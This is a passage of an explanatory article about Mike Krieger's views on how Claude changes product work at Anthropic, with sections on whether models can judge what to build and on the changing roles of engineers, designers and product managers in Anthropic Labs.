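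This weakens Krieger's argument as it applies to individual features. A team doesn't need to agree on whether people will like a feature if it can find out by next month. But a team that wants to know whether people still use a feature after four weeks has to wait four weeks, however fast Claude wrote it. Anthropic's staff are also unusual users, more interested in coding agents than most customers are.

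Trials help less with the coherent strategy that Krieger talked about in March 2025, because each feature can pass its own test while the product as a whole gets more confusing. In July 2026 he made a similar complaint about Anthropic's products. The company asked people to choose between chat, Cowork and Claude Code, and he doubted that an average person could explain the difference. Someone who had planned a program in Cowork might have to ask it for a paragraph to paste into Claude Code. All three products had plenty of users, so Anthropic would not have concluded from usage figures alone that it should combine them.

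### Could Claude make the choice?

Krieger predicted that models were more than a year from solving these problems, a forecast that could have been proven wrong by spring 2026. Nobody seems to have tested it directly, but two 2026 studies measured how well models choose between research directions.

The first is in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The company took Claude Code sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers were investigating an open-ended problem, such as why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken a detour. Claude models were given only the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether that proposal or the researcher's actual next step was better. Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Claude Mythos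 Preview, from April 2026, won 64%.

Anthropic chose these moments because the researcher had made a poor choice, so the 64% doesn't mean that Claude has better judgement than researchers. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* left this out and described the result as a comparison at "difficult junctures". In a footnote, Anthropic reports that at 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. At these rates, Claude would beat the researcher more than half the time only if over two-thirds of the researcher's choices were poor. The rise from 51% to 64% is better evidence because it compares models on the same moments, though with 129 moments each figure could be off by about eight points.

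*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tests something closer to choosing a project. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote proposals for AI safety research, and experienced researchers scored them from one to five. The researchers worked in groups of four. They first scored the proposals alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points and about which the researchers were strongly confident. For each pair, a model must pick the proposal the researchers preferred.

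Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did best, agreeing with the researchers 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Baig and colleagues estimate that another human researcher would agree 77% of the time. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, despite being among the best models on general tests of AI agents. The test had only 92 pairs, so each model's score has a margin of error of about ten points. That is too wide to rank the models reliably, and it makes even Fable 5's score hard to tell from guessing, though still lower than the human estimate.

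A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor Fable had much chance to think. By the commenter's estimate, the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, while Fable did little written reasoning and could not search the web. Either might reach a different opinion after more thought.

The study also has some bearing on Krieger's belief in getting people into a room. Before discussion, the researchers' agreement was only 53%, barely better than a coin toss. After discussion, and counting only confident judgements, it was 68%. Baig and colleagues measured this by comparing researchers with the pair they had not talked to, so the increase can't simply come from people giving way to their partner. Talking seems to have helped, although some of the increase comes from dropping the less confident judgements, and some of the disagreements were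 just misreadings.

These are research choices, and the skills may not carry over to product choices. A product team eventually finds out whether people use what it built, which could make product judgement easier for a model to learn. But the team also has to know its customers, know what the company has promised them, and get colleagues to go along with the decision, and neither study tested those abilities.

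Krieger's forecast looks right so far. Anthropic, which would benefit from saying otherwise, wrote in June 2026 that Claude still had large gaps in judgement when choosing goals. It gave "What should the team build next quarter?" as an example of a question for the most senior staff.

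## What did he say this means for engineers, designers, product managers and teams?

In June 2025, Krieger complained that engineering had changed but a new product still took much the same mix of engineers, designers and product managers as before. He told Lenny's Podcast that people were holding on to old assumptions. He expected the old way of building to become so painful that it would change a lot within a year.

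The complaint makes sense given his account of the bottleneck. Suppose one product manager can make enough decisions to keep six engineers busy. If Claude doubles what each engineer can build, the company needs a second product manager for the same six engineers, or the engineers have to make more of the decisions themselves. In later remarks, mostly about Anthropic Labs, Krieger leans towards having engineers and designers decide more. Designers there also do a lot of the building.

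### What engineers still need to know

Krieger predicted in March 2025 that engineers would mostly delegate work to AI and check the results. By summer 2026 he was working that way himself. He told AI Engineer's conference that he used to break an idea into steps and take the model through them. With early versions of the models that became Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, he began describing the result he wanted, letting Claude work on it, and then discussing the trade-offs it had made. Sometimes he had to ask Claude to explain them again for someone "a little dumber than you are".

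His boldest request was to convert a Labs project from Python to TypeScript so that it would be easier to deploy. The project had a couple of hundred thousand lines of code, and Krieger said he would once have called converting it a dumb idea. He set up a workflow in which Claude converted the code, checked it and reread both versions over a weekend, and on Monday he came back to a finished conversion. He gave no error figures, so it is hard to judge the quality of the new version. Krieger's own part was to notice that the Claude Code team had found a better way to deploy software, decide that switching was worth it, and ask Claude to do it.

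That kind of judgement takes technical knowledge. In March 2026 Dan Shipper told Krieger that Every had hired a "lightly technical" manager to run its writing product, mainly for the manager's sense of product and writing. A year earlier the coding models had not been good enough to make such a hire workable. Krieger saw the value of such people, but said Labs was still hiring for systems expertise.

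Krieger thought knowledge of distributed systems, software that runs across many machines, might be among the most useful skills left, though a colleague had told him they expected theirs to become useless. The week before, he had argued at length with Claude about whether a system needed Redis, a very fast data store, or could manage with Postgres, an ordinary database. He could do so only because he had used many such technologies himself. He said Claude could already debug live systems, but designing one still went better with someone who had thought through such questions.

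He also said products built on AI models need a skill that software engineers don't naturally have. When an agent keeps making a mistake, someone has to work out whether to reword its instructions or split it into two agents that each have less to remember. Labs gets this expertise from Anthropic's Applied AI team, whose job is helping customers with their prompts.

In 2025, looking back on his first year at Anthropic, Krieger said he had made the mistake of thinking mainly about headcount. The company did need more people, he said, but it had a greater need for a couple of "founder type engineers", people with an idea of their own and the technical ability to lead it, supported by the right designers and product people. He said he believed this ten times more than before.

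His example was Boris Cherny, a former Instagram engineer who started Claude Code from scratch as an internal project. In a May 2026 Platformer interview, *Claude Code's creator on the end of the software engineer*, Cherny recalled that the original Labs team had about five people. They built Claude Code, the Model Context Protocol and Claude's desktop app. That record is impressive, but people are less likely to remember projects that failed, even if engineers pursued them with equal energy, so a company can't judge from Claude Code how often this approach works.

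### Designers who write code

By 2025, some of Anthropic's designers and product managers had begun using Claude to turn their ideas into working demos. Krieger said this earlier prototyping was probably the biggest change in roles so far. A demo helps a team agree because everyone can try the same thing, while readers of a written proposal may each imagine something different.

Turning a demo into a finished product still took someone who knew what to ask Claude for and how to divide a change between the front end, which users see, and the back end, which stores and processes the data. Krieger said in June 2025 that these were difficult, specialised skills and that the work still needed an engineer.

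By March 2026, most designers in Labs had moved into a split role as designer and builder, and Krieger said they were contributing almost as much code as the engineers on the same projects. Some projects had what he called "almost a co-founder model", in which a designer who had the original idea pushed ahead with it and a software engineer followed to make sure it worked.

Claude was by then writing most of the code, so "almost as much code" means that designers were directing Claude nearly as much as engineers were, not that they had become equally good programmers. The pair includes an engineer because judging whether the code will be reliable takes more technical knowledge than directing Claude.

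Individual design skill also still mattered. Several people had joined Labs after polishing Anthropic's website, and Krieger noticed that they could take a prototype that looked "generically nice" and give it some character.

### What is left for product managers?

Krieger wanted product managers to start work earlier, while researchers were still training the model. He had said at a conference before the June 2025 interview that product people had the most effect when they worked with researchers, and by June he felt this much more strongly. In post-training, the later stage of training, researchers teach a model particular skills and behaviour. A product manager who joins them at that stage can influence what Claude is able to do, rather than having to design around what it already does.

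Krieger said anyone could build a product on Claude as it came, so Anthropic should concentrate on things that also needed changes to the model. For Claude 4, the company paired a member of its post-training team with product people to improve Claude's Artifacts panel. Krieger also described a product review where he suggested that a team working on a memory feature talk to the researchers, which the team had already been doing for weeks. He said the product managers who worked this way got the best feedback from engineers and researchers. Most companies don't train their own models, though, so their product managers can only partly follow this advice.

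Asked where product teams would still be valuable once models could build things for themselves, Krieger named three jobs. One was strategy, which stays hard for the reasons he gave about deciding what to build. Another was making products easy to understand. He saw a huge gap between people who were adept with AI tools and everyone else, and thought closing it took empathy and an understanding of psychology. He admitted some bias, having studied human-computer interaction.

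The remaining job was to show people what was possible. Krieger talked about "overhang", the difference between what the models and products can do and what people use them for each day. He had seen staff at a financial services company get excited during a demonstration of two Claude features working together. He described this job as a continuation of making products comprehensible, so the three jobs may be two. Having Claude write the code doesn't make a product much easier to explain or demonstrate, and a company that releases more products has more to explain.

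Labs nevertheless had only one product manager in March 2026, and project leads were rarely pure product managers. This is weaker evidence that teams don't need product managers than it seems, because early projects have few users to teach and few customers to reassure. Krieger also said Labs was hiring more product managers.

### Two-week projects at Anthropic Labs

Labs calls its projects "bets" and starts one only if somebody has extreme conviction about it and will "break through walls" to find out whether it works. Krieger wanted this conviction to be about the problem, because being too sure of a particular solution can be dangerous. When Labs reviewed some of the bets it had closed, it found that nobody on the team had really believed in them. People may remember having less faith in a project after it fails, but it is also easy to neglect a bet that everyone merely thinks is reasonable.

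The person with the idea works with a small group from product and engineering. Every two weeks, each project has a "persevere or pivot" review to decide whether to continue it, change it or close it. Krieger said in summer 2026 that Labs had closed projects in basically every cycle. Even at one closure per cycle, that would be about 26 a year. Closing projects this often is meant to make each closure feel less like a personal failure, though Krieger began one meeting about a closure by saying he was sad and frustrated.

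Reporting lines at Labs are separate from projects. Each project has a lead, who usually manages none of the other people working on it. Engineering managers look after the same people from one project to the next, coach them, and try to match them with work they find exciting. If reporting lines followed projects, Krieger said, Labs would have to reorganise every two weeks. He thought people were greatly exaggerating when they said the engineering manager's job was dying out.

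A project gets a permanent team only after it gains users. Claude Design, a tool for making visual designs, began with an improvised group. People used it once Anthropic released it, and after a big second release in June 2026, the project had staff hired specifically for it.

This arrangement helps mainly by keeping teams small, so they need less coordination. A team of $n$ people contains $n(n-1)/2$ pairs who may need to agree, so two people make one pair and eight people make 28. Krieger had experienced the difference at Artifact, his news app. He and Systrom worked alone for the first few months, then hired about eight people before they knew what users wanted. They then discussed what to do next on video calls with everyone present, when he would rather have talked it through in person.

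Coding agents can make this worse, because people get in one another's way sooner if each can cover more of the product. Krieger said that when Labs added people too quickly, they spent their time working out who would do what. One person would be planning to take on a task, and another would say their Claude could do it. He thought a second person was most useful once the project was big enough for each person to hold a complex part in their head, or when someone had been alone with an idea for a few weeks and needed fresh thinking.

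Working in small teams still requires some agreement. Somebody has to choose which bets continue, and the successful ones have to fit with everything else Anthropic sells. Giving small teams this much independence may well contribute to the confusing split between chat, Cowork and Claude Code that Krieger complained about.

Labs is also an unusually easy place to work this way because its staff are mostly former founders, it can borrow an infrastructure or prompting expert for a few weeks, and a new project has few customers to upset when it closes. Anthropic's main product has many more. About six months after Krieger became chief product officer, Anthropic redesigned Claude's chat app, and he received an angry email from a customer who had just recorded 20 hours of training material for the old version. A team responsible for an app like that, or for a bank's payments, can't disband after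 two bad weeks.

Every has a somewhat similar system, with one general manager for each product and a shared group of designers, marketers and others. But Every is also a small company. Krieger said that four or five people working on one problem move faster than the same people inside a more complicated organisation. That was true before AI wrote most of the code, as Instagram showed with 13 people. So it's hard to know how much of Labs' speed comes from Claude and how much from having few colleagues and obligations.

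### Where will experienced reviewers come from?

Teams like these suit experienced people. In the Hard Fork podcast episode *The A.I. Jobpocalypse* (30 May 2025), Krieger said Anthropic tended to hire engineers at or above the level it calls IC5, roughly an established professional. He was hesitant about hiring new graduates, partly because Anthropic wasn't developed enough as an organisation to run a really good internship programme. He has said elsewhere that it hadn't had a summer internship programme. He also expected the entry-level role to change over the next few years.

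He made an exception for less experienced engineers who were extremely good at using Claude. But he said even they would need mentoring to gain the judgement to avoid spending seven hours on work "to the wrong end" or producing a mess nobody could maintain a year later.

But Claude is taking over some of the work that used to teach this judgement. Krieger said Anthropic's most experienced engineers were running several copies of Claude at once, and that some of them would previously have given part of that work to a new engineer. He recalled that when Instagram changed how its app communicated with its servers, it did one conversion as an example and had about 20 engineers do the rest over a month. He would now give that job to Claude Opus 4. He didn't say that the 20 were beginners, but repeating a worked example across a codebase is a good way for a beginner to learn it.

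Anthropic can avoid the problem for a while by hiring people who trained elsewhere. If other companies do the same, fewer people will gain the experience needed to review Claude's work. A company that trains beginners pays for it now and may later lose them to a competitor.

Anthropic (2025) found similar worries among its own staff. In August 2025 it surveyed 132 engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. It also analysed 200,000 Claude Code transcripts from February and August of that year. On average, respondents said they used Claude in 59% of their work and that it made them 50% more productive. They recalled figures of 28% and 20% for a year earlier.

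The study supports Krieger's view that roles were beginning to overlap. Back-end engineers were building interfaces, and researchers were making their own visualisations. Designers were surprised that one back-end engineer had made a complicated interface, which the engineer credited to Claude. Employees in non-technical roles also used Claude Code, mostly to fix things like network problems. Respondents estimated that 27% of their work with Claude would not otherwise have been done.

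They used Claude for much more of their work than they could hand over to it. More than half said they could "fully delegate" between 0 and 20% of their work. Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* offers five ranges for the following year's forecast, and 0–20% is the lowest. If the question about current work had the same ranges, those respondents chose the lowest answer available, and some may not have been able to fully delegate anything. People also disagreed about whether "fully" allowed a quick check afterwards.

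So most of the work done with Claude still needed supervision, and several people worried about losing the ability to supervise it. Anthropic calls this the "paradox of supervision", because an engineer needs coding skills to supervise Claude but may lose them by relying on it. Engineers tracking down a difficult bug learn how the system works partly by reading code that turns out to be irrelevant. Claude often goes straight to the problem, so they miss that learning. A security engineer described one of Claude's proposals as clever in a dangerous way, like the work of a talented junior, and thought only someone with experience would have spotted the problem.

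Mentoring suffered as well. One person sent 80% to 90% of their questions to Claude, and a senior engineer was sad that junior colleagues came by less often, though the juniors were getting better answers and learning faster. About half of the interviewees said collaboration in their team hadn't changed. To make up for the loss of practice, a few engineers occasionally did a task without Claude, even when they knew it could do it.

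Others saw no problem. One said their skills were certainly fading but they no longer needed them. Another said that worrying about getting rusty assumes coding will someday go back to how it was. Cherny makes a similar argument from history. His grandfather programmed with punch cards, and each later generation stopped doing something the previous one had considered programming. But programmers could stop writing machine code because the software that translates their programs into it is extremely reliable. Claude still makes mistakes that people have to catch, and the Claude Code team keeps human reviewers for its riskiest changes.

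The survey wasn't anonymous, the interviewees were the first 53 people who responded, and only 31% of the people Anthropic messaged directly took part. Employees had some reason to praise their company's product, which makes their worries more believable than their productivity estimates. They were using Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, so the delegation figures are probably out of date. The concern about lost practice has probably grown since, because people now delegate more.

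### Cherny's "builders"

Cherny expects a more complete change than Krieger does. In February, Fortune (2026) reported that Cherny said the job title "software engineer" could be gone by the end of the year. By May he was slightly more cautious, telling Platformer that the title could start to disappear by year's end and that something like "builder" might replace it.

He based this partly on his own team, where everyone codes, including the designer and the product manager. The team's manager hadn't written code for 15 years before joining. Cherny hadn't written a line of code in more than six months, though he was building things all day. He told a conference in June that Anthropic likes to hire generalists, such as people who know both engineering and design, as Fortune (2026) reported.

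Cherny doesn't expect this to reduce the work for people who make software. He thought some companies would need fewer engineers because each could do more, while others would hire many more because they could start more products. He predicted 100 times as many engineers as today, counting everyone who writes code or directs agents to write it. If the world has 20 million software engineers now, that would be two billion people, so he must be including many who would ask an agent for a program as part of some other job. The forecast is therefore little help in estimating how many people will make a living as specialists.

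A colleague without a technical background once asked Krieger to change an internal product. Krieger realised he would only pass the request on to Claude, so he suggested the colleague ask Claude directly. But he still pairs designers with engineers and hires people for what they know about systems, which suggests he expects specialists to remain.

LeadDev, a publication about leading engineering teams, reported the objection that the term "builder" leaves out the complexity of engineering. It preferred a middle position in which engineers spend less time on syntax and experienced ones still decide what ships. Cherny comes fairly close to this position when he qualifies his claim that coding is "solved". He means the kind of coding he does, on fairly new and simple codebases, and he agreed that models still make mistakes in the large, complicated codebases that many of Anthropic's customers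 have.

Cherny was also more encouraging than Krieger about beginners. Asked what a 22-year-old with a new computer science degree should do, he said that entry-level jobs still existed, but that anyone at all entrepreneurial should start a company. Founders get a lot of practice deciding what to build and find out quickly if users dislike it, but they are less likely to have a senior engineer nearby to tell them that the underlying system won't last. Cherny said his own team was hiring as fast as it could and was "constantly bottlenecked on good engineers".
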